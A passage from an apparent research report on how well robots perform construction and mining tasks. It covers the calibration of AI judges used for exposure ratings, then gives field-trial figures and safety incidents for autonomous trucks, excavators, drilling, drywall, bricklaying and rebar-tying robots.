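The paper illustrates the problem with a worker who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none.

In the real data, the workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while individual judges accepted from 3.0% to 97.9%. The typical judge scored 1.18 points too low. Correcting the average would not have been enough, because the judge whose average was closest to the workers' still accepted 78.4% of the answers. Its scores were clustered near the cut-off, so a small shift moved many of them across it.

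The judges ordered the answers better than chance, but only modestly well. When a worker preferred one of two answers to the same task, the median judge agreed 63% of the time, against 50% for chance. A simple statistical model that used only the words in the answers did about as well. The judges therefore get the order right only loosely, and mostly by comparison with how badly they set the level.

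A judge of written answers has the answer in front of it, whereas a rater of what robots can do needs information about which machines exist and where they have worked. But "only in a purpose-built setting" is more clearly defined than a score of 7 out of 9. The study shows that a plausible ranking is no evidence that the shares are right, but because of these differences it can't show whether the E grades are too high or too low.

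The shares of physical work change as follows if some of the grades are wrong:

| Error in the grades | Any setting | Structured or harder | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| A tenth of E0 hours belong in E1 | 77% | 24% | 2% |
| A tenth of E1 hours belong in E2 | 74% | 29% | 2% |
| A tenth of E2 hours belong in E3 | 74% | 24% | 4% |
| Every grade above E0 is one step too high | 24% | 2% | 0% |
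| Every grade below E3 is one step too low | 100% | 74% | 24% |

The last two rows are extreme, but neither changes the ranking of tasks by how easy they are for robots, except by creating some ties. The smaller errors are more realistic. They barely affect the headline figure, but one of them doubles the unstructured share, because E3 is so small that a few tasks misplaced from the much larger E2 can greatly inflate it. The count that suits most building work is therefore the least reliable of the three.

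A ranking of occupations is less sensitive to grading errors than the shares are, but such errors can still change it. Suppose an assembler spends 90% of the week on E1 tasks and a driver spends 70% on E3 tasks, with the rest of both jobs in E0. The assembler ranks higher. If every grade above E0 were one step too high, correcting the grades would move the assembler's E1 tasks to E0 and the driver's E3 tasks to E2. The assembler would then score 0% and the driver 70%, reversing their ranking even though the graders had put no two tasks in the wrong order.

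Lyu and Thompson similarly found that how well a judge ordered individual answers was unrelated to how well its occupation averages matched the workers'. Each answer had only one rating, so the workers' averages were noisy, which may partly explain the result.

The standardised index of Sartor and colleagues is less vulnerable to this kind of error, but only because it has no level. Anthropic's index has one, which makes it more useful for planning but easier to get wrong. Driving and general repair are at opposite ends of the scale, so the broad contrast between them should hold despite most errors of level. The trades in between have tasks mostly near the line between E1 and E2, so their grades need checking against what robots have done on working sites.

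## Trials of machines that survey, inspect and dig

On working sites, robots have gone furthest with tasks that depend mainly on mobility, such as carrying rock, digging bulk earth and photographing progress. Digging still involves some manipulation, since an excavator has to fill its bucket, but loose soil doesn't need a careful grip. The longest record comes from mining, where some trucks have driven themselves since 2008.

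### Haul trucks in mines

A haul truck carries ore or waste rock from a digger to a crusher or dump along the mine's private roads. The first commercial autonomous fleets started work in Chile and Australia, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review funded by NIOSH, the US agency for workplace safety research. The review gives a worldwide total of 1,070 trucks in 2022. The trade publication Mining Technology puts the total at 3,832 in July 2025, more than half of them in China. Quarries are starting to use autonomous trucks too.

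Most output figures come from the companies involved. *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks* reports that Komatsu's customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes with its system. At the mining company Rio Tinto, autonomous trucks outperformed manned trucks by 14% on average, according to a report cited in *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023). People still supervise the trucks from control rooms, maintain them and drive the other vehicles in the pit. Mining companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies, although mines may need fewer drivers and more maintenance specialists.

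Driverless trucks have a better safety record than manned ones, but how much better depends on which incidents are counted. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned ones, though most of the autonomous sites were in Australia and may have differed in other ways. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, compared all the recorded safety incidents at one Western Australian mine and found a much smaller gap, with 866 per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for manned ones. The usual hazard was drivers' lack of awareness for manned trucks and the condition of the road for driverless ones.

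People kept operating the diggers that loaded these trucks for years. In underground mines, an operator often fills a loader's bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives itself to the dump and back. Driving a fixed route was easier to automate than filling a bucket, because the pile changes shape with every scoop. In 2023, Haight and Burgess-Limerick foresaw no automated excavators for mining in the near future.

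### Excavators without an operator

Three years later, excavators were digging on American construction sites with nobody in the cab. Former engineers at the robot-taxi company Waymo founded Bedrock Robotics in 2024 to fit sensors and a computer to ordinary excavators. The company first tested its system under supervision with the contractor Sundt on a 53-hectare factory site in Phoenix, Arizona. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* describes machines of 20 to 80 tons that used laser scanners, GPS and eight cameras.

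In that trial, the excavators loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock into trucks that people drove. Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in all. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that Sundt's project manager said Bedrock's machines made up about 10% of equipment use on the site. The volume shows that the machines did useful work, but judging their speed would also require the hours they took.

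In August 2026, Bedrock began running excavators with no operator in the cab on three projects. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, lists a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, an earthworks site in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a project with Zachry Construction that involves 1.2 million cubic yards of earth, of which the excavators may dig only part. The excavators clear ground, dig down high areas, fill low ones and make rough cuts for foundations. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine calls for human help if it gets stuck. Crews still organise access and traffic around it, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026).

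In late October, Dina (2026) reported in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that Bedrock's excavators had done paid work since mid-August and that more contractors had signed up. Some of the new money will pay for field teams to keep the machines running, so removing the operator does not remove all the labour. Bedrock says its excavators are approaching human productivity. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* cautions that the deployments are still too small and recent to show how reliable the machines are.

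Researchers have compared autonomous digging with human work more directly, but in short tests. *AES* (2020) describes an excavator that took about 6% longer per truck-loading cycle than an experienced operator but carried more in each bucket, so the two moved about the same amount per hour. The machine in *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) dug a pit at nearly the usual human pace. In *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026), a small digging robot took 15 scoops of about 6 kg each without human intervention. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) reports 40 trials of a harder task, digging out individual rocks.

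| Test | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Load clean material into a truck | About 25 seconds per cycle | 23.6 seconds |
| Dig a pit in a test field | 32 seconds per cycle | About 30 seconds, from a separate study |
| Scoop from a small pile | 39–47 seconds per scoop | 32 seconds |
| Dig out boulders | 70% success | 83% success |

In the boulder trials, the machine and the human operator each succeeded 90% of the time with small rocks in soft soil. In hard soil, the machine's success rate with small rocks fell to 50% and the operator's fell to 80%. When the bucket hid a rock from view, the operator remembered where it was. The machine also struggled when debris built up around the rock.

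Gravis Robotics also automates existing excavators, and investors put $200 million into it in the same week that Bedrock announced its launch. The trade reporter Matthew Thibault writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) that until recently the most successful robots in construction were small machines for repetitive tasks. Caterpillar joined with the robotics company FieldAI in September to make more of its own machines autonomous (Thibault, *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation*, 2026).

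### From survey to finished trench

*Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* gives a well-documented example of how people and a machine divide a digging job. The pit measured 15.6 by 11.5 metres and was about one metre deep, which meant digging out roughly 180 cubic metres of soil. Software first built a map of the field from a scan, and a user marked on it where to dig. The excavator then planned its own sequence of positions and scoops, drove between positions, dug the pit and refined the surface. There was no truck to take the soil away, so the machine had to move some of it more than once.

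People would have much more to do on a trench for a water pipe in a street. The last column of this table shows a likely division of work if the contractor used a machine like the one in the test.

| Step | Pit in the test field | Pipe trench in a street |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the ground | Researchers, with mapping software | Surveyor |
| Find buried pipes and cables | Not part of the test | Specialist with a detector, then an operator digging carefully |
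| Choose where to dig | User, on the map | Engineer and site manager |
| Plan the positions and scoops | Machine | Machine |
| Dig open stretches | Machine | Machine |
| Dig close to pipes and cables | Not part of the test | Operator, with a spotter on the ground |
| Support the sides | Not part of the test | Crew |
| Finish the bottom | Machine | Machine, then crew |
| Check the line and depth | Researchers | Surveyor |

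A spotter watches the excavator's bucket from close by and signals the operator to stop if a pipe appears. According to *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), searching for buried pipes and cables demands a high level of judgement and skill from the operator.

Accurate depth also matters more in a trench than in a pit. The excavator in *HEAP* (2021) shaped two embankments with average errors of 3 and 5 centimetres, which is accurate enough for most earthworks. A drain with a fall of 1 in 100 drops 3 centimetres over 3 metres, so an error of that size could leave part of the trench level or sloping the wrong way. The crew would have to correct it with the layer of sand or gravel under the pipe.

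Some contractors already use autonomous machines to dig trenches on easier ground. Bechtel has used excavators from Built Robotics, an American company, on solar projects in Texas, where a trench can run across an open field. Haydon, one of Bedrock's customers, has started with bulk earthmoving and plans to test trench work later.

### Driving piles on solar farms

A solar farm's panels stand on thousands of steel piles, set in regular rows whose coordinates are already in the digital plan. Built Robotics sells a converted Caterpillar excavator that carries up to 224 piles. It finds each location, drives in a pile with a vibrating hammer and records the result. This replaces separate surveying, delivery, driving and inspection steps.

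Built Robotics estimates that two people with the machine can install 300 piles a day, compared with about 100 for a conventional crew, according to pv magazine (2023). It also advertises a rate of one pile every 73 seconds. At that rate, 300 piles would take just over six hours, so the daily estimate leaves some time for reloading and delays. Both figures come from the manufacturer, and they don't show how many piles went in at the wrong angle or stopped short on a buried rock.

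Contractors' decisions are better evidence that the machine is useful. In September 2025, the solar builder Blattner signed a three-year agreement to use dozens of Built Robotics' robots across the United States. RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025) says the robots will help Blattner's crews with pile driving, surveying, material handling, drilling and trenching. ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* adds that the pile drivers can work around the clock.

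This success covers only a small part of pile driving. According to the manufacturer's *Technical Specifications* (2026), the machine can handle piles up to 20 feet (about 6 metres) long and 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg). The piles under bridges and tall buildings are often much longer and heavier, and crews may have to drive them on cramped sites.

### Marking floors and ceilings

Before a crew puts up interior walls, someone has to mark the walls' positions on the concrete floor. A layout robot can do this by drawing lines from the digital plan. The work needs almost no dexterity, but the robot must track its own position precisely.

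*A Novel Camera-to-Robot Calibration Method for Vision-Based Floor Measurements* (2026) reviews the accuracy of floor-marking robots. One that marked out stands for trade fairs had an average error of 28 mm, which is tolerable for an exhibition but could leave a kitchen too narrow for its cupboards. A system from 2023 drew lines to within 10 to 15 mm. By 2025, the maker of a commercial robot called Mark.One was reporting a positioning accuracy of 1 mm, using a camera that faces the floor. These figures are for clear floors. On a building site, a person still has to sweep the slab and move any materials that cover it, and the robot would reproduce any mistake in the plan.

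Ceilings are hard for robots to mark. Workers mark them to show where to drill or fix anchors, and the marks must be accurate to a few millimetres. Ground robots can reach only so high and need a clear, strong floor to drive on. A drone avoids both limits, but *Aerial Layouting* (2026) notes that ordinary drones are accurate only to within centimetres. One reason is that drones tilt as they fly, and a one-degree tilt moves a pen tip half a metre above the drone's centre by almost 9 mm. The paper presents a flexible, motorised tip that corrects for the drone's movements. *Chasing Millimeters* (2023) shows an aerial robot marking points on a concrete ceiling at a construction site.

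### Robots that walk a site

Inspection needs even less contact with the building, because a robot only has to carry its cameras to the right places. In July 2026, the British contractor McLaren announced that it would use Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, with navigation technology from FieldAI. McLaren had already tested Spot on several sites, including the refurbishment of a London School of Economics building (Stanton, 2026, *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*).

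McLaren's robots will take 360-degree photographs, make laser scans and patrol for safety problems. The scans will help staff compare the building with its digital model, but people will still have to decide which differences matter and have them fixed. The company expects more reliable monitoring and earlier warning of installation faults, though these are not results from the tests. McLaren found the robot promising enough in the tests to use it again.

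In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Robotic Cyber-Physical System for Automated Reality Capture and Visualization* (2024), a robot dog walked a 42-metre indoor route in 3 minutes and 50 seconds and sent back six panoramic images. At its set speed of 0.4 metres per second, the walking would take less than two minutes, so slowing, turning and taking pictures must have taken more than half the time. Researchers had to fix a visual marker every 8 metres along the route so that the robot could find its way. If they mounted a marker at a slightly wrong angle, the robot drifted further off course as it walked away from the marker. Narrow doorways also caused trouble until the researchers put markers beside them.

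Stairs in unfinished buildings also remain difficult for robot dogs, and most research on their use in construction has kept them on one floor, according to *Learning Transferability* (2026). A contractor could leave a robot on each floor or have someone carry one between floors, but both options reduce the labour saved.

### Ground, tolerances and plans

Open ground gives a machine room to pass obstacles and to be slightly off course without hitting anything. One underground mine gave up on installing semi-autonomous loaders because its ramps spiralled too tightly. Human drivers got round the bends by forcing the turn, sometimes scraping the walls, while the loaders stopped whenever they came too close to the walls. Even a wide road can cause problems if its surface changes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 reported incidents with autonomous trucks in Western Australia's records, ten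 of which involved skidding on wet roads. Human drivers notice rain, slow down and warn each other, but the trucks relied on people to set lower speed limits for the wet sections.

Digging is also forgiving because the machine or its crew can often correct mistakes. If an excavator leaves a cut 5 centimetres too shallow, it can take another scoop. If it digs too deep, the crew can put soil back, although under a foundation they also have to compact it. But more digging cannot repair a cut power cable, so the average digging error is a poor guide to whether a machine is safe to use near buried cables and pipes.

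A machine can follow a digital plan without anyone steering it, but people have to make sure the plan matches the site. At an Australian mine in 2018, someone entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drilling rig. The rig drove past a line of cones into an area where people were working and stopped about 15 metres from a manned rig, after workers called the control room. Construction robots face a similar risk in refurbishment because old buildings often differ from their drawings. A solar farm on an empty field has fewer old structures that a machine might unexpectedly encounter.

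### Keeping people out of the work zone

Mines made autonomous trucks practical partly by keeping people away from them. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises operators to separate autonomous machines from manned ones where possible, control who enters the area, and consider separate roads for light vehicles. It also says the machines should shut down safely if part of the system fails.

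Exclusion zones depend on the procedures that maintain them. Eighteen of the 53 truck incidents happened when a manned vehicle came into an autonomous truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In one case in 2014, an autonomous truck turned across the path of a water cart at about 40 km/h. The truck's turning loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground, and the cart's driver didn't know where the truck was heading. The truck detected the cart but couldn't stop in time.

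Another incident happened because workers misunderstood why two trucks had stopped, not because any part of the system had broken. The trucks had lost communication, and two workers went to move them by hand. When the workers switched off their own vehicles' tracking systems, the trucks no longer detected anything in their way and started moving as the workers were boarding, and one worker had to step clear.

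Having one person supervise several machines doesn't by itself prevent accidents. In 2019, a trainee at a coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers by camera. While the trainee dealt with a fault on one, another reversed into a manned excavator and kept pushing it for about 14 seconds. The excavator's driver was unhurt. The site had a rule against manned machines working in an active bulldozer's lane, but no collision-avoidance system was running.

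Bedrock depends less on keeping people away from its machines. According to Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites*, the company says its excavators need no barriers because they stop when a person or an unauthorised object gets too close and wait until the area is clear. It has also used virtual boundaries to limit where the machines can go. Stopping works better for an excavator than for a heavy truck at speed because an excavator moves slowly and usually stays in one place while it digs. But a bucket full of rock can still spill, and the sensors have to detect a person who walks up from behind a pile of earth.

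Frequent stops also reduce output. Suppose an excavator stops for three minutes each time someone comes too close. It loses 5% of its working time if this happens ten times in a ten-hour shift, and half if it happens ten times an hour. The same machine could therefore be much more productive on a remote earthworks site than beside a busy road.

Inside a building, a fixed exclusion zone may be impossible because plumbers, plasterers and electricians need the same corridors. *Robotic deployment on construction sites* (2024) discusses a proposal for safety zones around robots, with boundaries that change as the work does. A contractor could also run the robot at night, which would work for photographing a floor or marking it out, as long as the day's crews have left the floor clear.

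## Trials of machines that drill, finish, lay and fasten

Inside a building, most robots that touch the structure repeat one action, such as drilling a hole, sanding a joint or laying a brick. These actions need more manipulation than digging does, because the tool has to meet a solid surface within a few millimetres of the right spot and press with the right force. But the machine always uses the same tool, and a digital plan often gives every position. Contractors have used such machines on commercial jobs for years, and some have published how fast the machines worked and what people still had to do.

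### Drilling ceilings

A large building needs thousands of ceiling anchors to hold up its pipes, ducts and cable trays. To place one by hand, a worker measures the position from a drawing, marks it, and drills upward into concrete from a ladder or lift. The Jaibot, a wheeled robot from the toolmaker Hilti, does the marking and drilling together. It takes the hole positions from a building model, a digital plan of the structure and its services. A total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances, locates the drill bit to within 5 mm. An operator with a tablet drives the robot to each work area, where its arm drills every hole within reach. According to Hilti, the robot can first scan its path for pipes and beams. ENR reported that the operator can skip a hole if the drill hits a steel bar inside the concrete.

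In *Implementation of a Robotic System for Overhead Drilling Operations*, Xu, Holgate and colleagues (2021) followed a Jaibot drilling robot on a Dubai skyscraper in September 2020. The research team came from New York University Abu Dhabi, the main contractor ALEC, and Hilti, whose staff operated the robot. In a basement test, ALEC found that drilling by hand took about 270 seconds per hole. The robot drilled at least 400 holes in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, although the paper also gives 48 seconds for the same test.

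The robot then moved to four upper floors where other trades were working. Over nine days it drilled 1,537 holes, of which 96 (about 6%) failed. A hole could fail because the bit struck steel or the building differed from its model. The robot could not detect such differences and kept drilling at the planned coordinates. It averaged 86.5 seconds per good hole while running, but it ran for only 3.86 hours a day.

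### From seconds per hole to holes per day

The robot's advantage depends on how much of the working day the comparison covers. The table below starts from the Dubai measurements and adds the rest of the work step by step. It assumes that one worker drilling by hand takes 270 seconds a hole, that the operator stays with the robot for an eight-hour day, and that a worker drills any holes the robot misses. The last two rows also use made-up figures of 100 holes too close to walls or columns for the arm to reach and two hours a day of preparation that hand drilling would not need.

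| What the count includes | Working time per hole | Speed relative to hand drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Basement test | 72 s | 3.8 times |
| Live site, only while the robot was running | 87 s | 3.1 times |
| The operator's whole day | 180 s | 1.5 times |
| Redoing the 96 failed holes by hand | 186 s | 1.5 times |
| Drilling 100 unreachable holes by hand | 191 s | 1.4 times |
| Two hours of extra preparation a day | 230 s | 1.2 times |

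The third row gives the time per good hole, nine eight-hour days divided by 1,441 holes. Most of the robot's advantage disappears in this row because it stood idle for more than half the day. Xu and colleagues attribute the lost time to moving the robot, clearing the floor, waiting for approved drawings and working around other trades. They had no record of how long the preparation took. If the other figures in the table stayed the same, about four extra hours of preparation a day would cancel the robot's advantage.

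Failed and unreachable holes make little difference here because they are only 12% of the total. The share could be much larger in a building with many small rooms. If workers had to drill 30% of the holes by hand, the whole job could go at most 3.3 times as fast, even if the robot drilled the rest instantly.

The table may also understate the robot's performance. If the operator had other work to do during the idle hours, the fifth row would fall to 109 seconds a hole, or 2.5 times the speed of hand drilling. The worker in the basement test did not have to wait for other trades, and would probably have been slower on the upper floors too. On its longest day, the robot drilled almost 300 holes in seven hours, at about 85 seconds each, compared with 107 by hand in eight hours. The robot also tended to take less time per hole on longer days, perhaps because set-up and calibration were spread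 over more holes, but nine days are too few to be sure.

### Other drilling jobs

A contractor's pilot in Austin, Texas, had a similar result, reported in less detail. In *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary*, Clark (2025), the contractor's director of field engineering, reports that one operator used a Jaibot to lay out and drill 355 of 378 holes in 12 working hours, or about two minutes a hole. The rest, about 6%, were left for another method. Clark also says the robot saved roughly two weeks because it needed no floor marks and could start before the crew had poured the ground slab. Time per hole does not include this saving. The robot could not drill ceilings above 16.5 feet (5 metres), and the other trades had to settle their anchor positions earlier than usual.

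The comparison also depends on what the contractor would otherwise have done. *Diverge Unveils New Technology to Facilitate Overhead Drilling* (2024), by the contractor Hensel Phelps, describes a subcontractor using a Jaibot to drill about 3,000 holes in a laboratory building for the US National Institutes of Health. Hensel Phelps says the machine was much faster than marking and drilling by hand. But the original plan was to set inserts into the concrete before it hardened, which would have taken far fewer hours than manual drilling. The crew had to drill only because the basement design was late. A robot that is faster than hand drilling may still take more hours than setting inserts.

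Drilling robots have since been used on larger jobs. Robots from the fastener company Fischer drilled nearly 9,000 holes in a German motorway tunnel and nearly 5,000 in the ceilings of a Dutch apartment block, according to Global Construction Review's *Driller bots relieve workers on major projects*. In June 2026, The Construction Index's *Fischer robots at work in Frankfurt* reported that the contractor Züblin was using them to drill about 16,000 holes in an office building. A Züblin manager praised their accuracy and said they protect workers' joints. The robots record the time and depth of each hole and every strike on steel, which would provide the data for a good time study, but the article gives no speeds.

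Floors are easier to drill than ceilings because the robot can rest its weight on the tool. DEWALT and August Robotics sell a floor-drilling robot for data centres, where installers bolt rows of server racks to a concrete slab. *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that it drills within about 3 mm of the planned position. The time saving claimed in the title is hard to judge without knowing how many robots and workers were compared, since several robots can work together. TIME named the machine one of the year's best inventions in October 2026 (DEWALT, 2026), which is better evidence of interest than of productivity.

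Weak comparisons are an old problem in this field. The Norwegian company nLink filmed its ceiling-drilling robot competing against a man with a drill, and the reviewer in ProTradeCraft's *Man vs. Robot in Hole Drilling Contest* thought the man looked clumsy and badly organised. An experienced worker would have copied the positions from a marked pole instead of measuring each one overhead. Even so, the reviewer doubted that anyone could keep up with the robot for eight hours. nLink's robot was an early entrant, and *Drilly*, the company's retrospective account of it, describes a 2018 contract as its "culminating project".

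### Putting something in the hole

A faster drill would do little to speed up these jobs. In *Tripody* (2026), a laboratory robot drilled 15 holes in a regular pattern, 3.2 metres above the floor, at an average of 13 seconds each, including the move between holes. The largest position error was 4.5 mm. The holes were narrower than those in Dubai, but the gap between 13 and 86.5 seconds suggests that a site robot spends most of its running time on work other than drilling.

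Fitting the anchor is harder than drilling the hole. In *Dual-Arm Construction Robot for Automatic Fixation of Structural Parts to Concrete Surfaces* (2024), a two-armed laboratory robot took 9 minutes 28 seconds to fix one side of a part to a concrete wall. Including tool changes, drilling took 2 minutes 44 seconds, hammering in the anchor 4 minutes 28 seconds and tightening the nut 1 minute 49 seconds. Hammering took longest partly because the robot missed the hole at first and spent a minute searching for it in a spiral.

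A machine can drill, anchor and bolt into a real ceiling when a person operates it remotely. In *A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works* (2025), one such machine completed all three steps in concrete and gypsum at three sites. In smooth acrylic it could only drill, because the anchors had too little friction to grip. The nine experiments tested whether the hardware works and did not compare it with a human crew.

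On commercial sites, people usually still install the anchors. At the Frankfurt office building, crews follow the two robots and do this by hand, Walls & Ceilings reports. A rater who had seen only the drilling would therefore give "install ceiling hangers" too high an exposure score if it were rated as one task.

### Finishing and painting walls

Interior walls in many countries are plasterboard, also called drywall. After fixing the boards, workers cover the joints with tape and a paste called joint compound, let it dry, sand it smooth, and repeat until the joints no longer show. A robot from the San Francisco company Canvas sprays the compound and sands it with an arm on a wheeled base. The arm uses force control, measuring how hard the sander is pressing and moving in or out to keep the pressure steady. A robot that only followed a flat plane from the building model would scrape through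 the paper where a board bulged and miss the places where it dipped.

Robots can spray a single thick layer on one day and sand it the next, which shortens the job by around 60%, according to Walls & Ceilings. The Robot Report gives the manual time as five days. The saving is in calendar days, most of which a wall spends drying, so it does not measure the labour saved. If a finisher worked on a wall for one hour a day over five days, and a robot's operator for three hours a day over two days, the robot would finish the wall three days sooner but take six hours of labour instead of five.

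Much of the remaining work is at the edges of the wall. Canvas's earlier model could reach only some of the walls in a building, its co-founder Kevin Albert told The Robot Report. The compact model that followed has all-wheel steering to get into tight corners, and Canvas says it finishes right up to neighbouring walls and ceilings. It works on walls up to 12 feet (3.7 metres) high, and the larger model on walls up to 15.5 feet, according to *Construction Gets a Boost With 1200CX Drywall Robot From Canvas*. Both machines may be too big for a cupboard or a stairwell. Someone also has to cover the windows, sockets and finished floors before spraying.

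ENR reported that Canvas operated the machines with its own staff until the end of 2021, often as the drywall subcontractor, and then began training contractors' employees to use them. By 2025, large American builders including Suffolk, DPR and Turner had increased their use of tools such as Canvas's, according to Building Design+Construction's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably*.

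*JLG acquires robotics developer* (2026) reported in January that JLG, a maker of lifting platforms, had bought Canvas. ENR noted that the parties did not disclose the price. Six months later, JLG was previewing a drywall robot that a worker controls. Lift and Hoist International's *JLG previews the Canvas Robotics drywall robot* (2026) says it can cut the number of "touchpoints" in finishing a wall by up to 40%. The machine produces a Level 4 finish, the usual standard under flat paint. The sale could mean that the technology was valuable or that a small company struggled to sell it alone, and the published terms do not show which.

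Painting a bare wall takes even less force control than sanding, because a sprayer on a robot arm can cover the wall evenly without touching it. But a painter also fills dents, masks, and cuts in (paints a clean line by hand where two colours meet). In a room with many doors and windows, these jobs may take longer than covering the wall, so an output figure in square metres per hour would be most misleading there.

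### Laying bricks and blocks

Bricklaying robots differ mainly in how much of the site work they take over. SAM100, made by Construction Robotics, lays bricks alongside a crew. *How robots are changing the construction industry* (Alsever, 2019) describes 20 masons building a huge dormitory at a naval station in Illinois. They spent far less time spreading mortar and laying bricks than masons used to, and more time checking quality and cleaning the joints. The crew was still large because the joints had to be finished before the wall was complete.

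The Australian company FBR took the opposite approach with Hadrian X, a truck with a long arm that places blocks from a single position. Because the truck rarely moves, it takes less time to set up, but it needs room to park and clear space above the house. It corrects for the arm's vibration and movement as it works. In its first commercial build, a community centre in Western Australia in 2020, it averaged 174 blocks an hour and peaked at 228, according to The Market Online. The average is a better basis for planning than the peak.

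The company had earlier promised a much higher speed, which Architect's *Follow This Brick-Laying Robot's First Outdoor Build* gave as 1,000 bricks an hour. How close the machine has come depends on the unit. Caballar (2022), in *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction*, reports that it laid one block every 45 to 50 seconds, or 72 to 80 an hour. Each block was 12 times the size of a standard brick, so this is equivalent to about 860 to 960 bricks an hour. A rate in blocks per hour means little without the block size, and neither figure can be compared with a mason's count of ordinary bricks.

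FBR reported laying more than 285 blocks an hour in trials by October 2025, according to Electronics360's *Bricklaying robot stacks 360 blocks an hour to speed up homebuilding* (2025), though the headline gives 360. The Robot Report wrote that the company also arranged a demonstration programme of five to ten single-storey houses in the United States. Construction adhesive holds the blocks together instead of mortar, so a builder who wants a traditional brick front still needs masons.

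Monumental, a Dutch start-up, uses small machines that fit on ordinary sites. One robot brings bricks and another brings mortar to a third, which lays them. Fortune (2024) reports that the robots have chunky wheels for gravel and sand and steer around people with methods from self-driving cars. They completed a 15-metre office façade, and *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (Wessling, 2026) shows that the company was still active in September 2026. Monumental sells finished brickwork at about the price of a human crew, after earlier companies had failed to persuade builders to buy expensive machines. The newsletter Bricks & Bytes notes that Monumental has not published how long its robots run without stopping or how their speed compares with a crew's. Its work on several sites at once is good evidence of demand, particularly where bricklayers are scarce,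 but does not show how many people are needed to support each robot.

### Tying reinforcing bars

Before a concrete bridge deck is poured, ironworkers lay a grid of steel bars, called rebar, and twist wire around the crossings to hold the bars in place, bending over thousands of times. TyBot, from Advanced Construction Robotics of Pittsburgh, travels above the deck on a frame, finds each crossing with cameras and ties it. The frame runs on the rails that crews set up along the deck for the machine that levels the concrete. These rails solve most of the mobility problem, so TyBot is common on bridges but unsuited to a typical basement, which lacks them.

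Construction Dive reported that TyBot made 17,823 rebar ties in two shifts on a bridge in Wisconsin, and that a worker makes 150 to 250 an hour. If the shifts lasted eight hours, the robot averaged 1,114 an hour, at least four times a worker's rate. Making the same number of ties by hand would take 71 to 119 hours of labour.

The robot still needs workers, mostly to assemble and supervise it. One version takes two workers and a crane operator up to four hours to assemble, and then needs one supervisor to reload the wire and watch for hazards, Global Construction Review reports. On the Wisconsin deck, that would come to 28 worker-hours, 12 for assembly and 16 for supervision, so the robot would cut tying labour by a factor of between 2.5 and 4.2. On a deck ten times the size, assembly would still take 12 worker-hours, and the factor would rise to between 4.1 and 6.9. The newer TyBot 3.0 takes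 about two hours to set up, by the maker's estimate in Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0*.

TyBot ties rebar, but placing the bars is a separate job. Its maker says the robot saves at least 25% of the time for installing rebar, much less than its tying speed suggests. If tying took 30% of the installation time and the robot cut that part by 80%, the saving would be 24%. The company also sells IronBot, which lifts and places the bars, and says the two machines together save up to 50%.

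IronPros' *Rebar-Tying Robot Cuts Labor Hours and Work Duration on PA Bridge Replacement* describes a Pennsylvania bridge project on which Brayman Construction carefully recorded its crews' production. ForConstructionPros reports that Brayman's chairman, Stephen Muck, also co-founded the company that makes the robot, TyBot. Brayman's records may be accurate, but it had a conflict of interest. Continued use by other firms is stronger evidence. Shelby Erectors, a rebar contractor, completed more than 275,000 ties with TyBot on a Florida highway project, and the maker counts over 65 projects in the United States.

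### Welding structural steel

Factories bring parts to a welding robot, but steel columns on a building site are too heavy to move this way, so the robot has to go to the joint. The Japanese builder Shimizu developed the Robo-Welder to do this. It measures the groove between two column sections with a laser, because the gap varies slightly from column to column, and an arm then fills the groove with many layers of weld.

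Column joints suit a welding robot because they are long, thick and alike, so the arm can weld for a long time after each set-up. People still line up the columns, move the equipment and inspect the finished weld. A small bracket under a beam takes a similar amount of preparation but provides only a few minutes of welding. A fair comparison with a human welder would count all of this time and include the joints the arm cannot reach.

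### Have small machines done best?

In August 2026 the trade press judged that small robots for repetitive tasks had done best, drawing on comments to Construction Dive by Daniel Ahmoye, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. Ahmoye gave drilling, painting, bricklaying and floor layout as examples. He spoke cautiously of "positive experimentation" and of robots that could move around a site "in a controlled environment".

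The drilling record supports him best. Different contractors have used the same kinds of machine on several buildings, and the jobs have grown larger. In 2025, contractors used robots mainly for layout, drilling and moving materials, according to a BuiltWorlds survey reported by Construction Briefing. Repetition explains this pattern better than machine size does. TyBot spans a bridge deck and Hadrian X fills a truck, but both depend on doing the same thing thousands of times with little travel in between.

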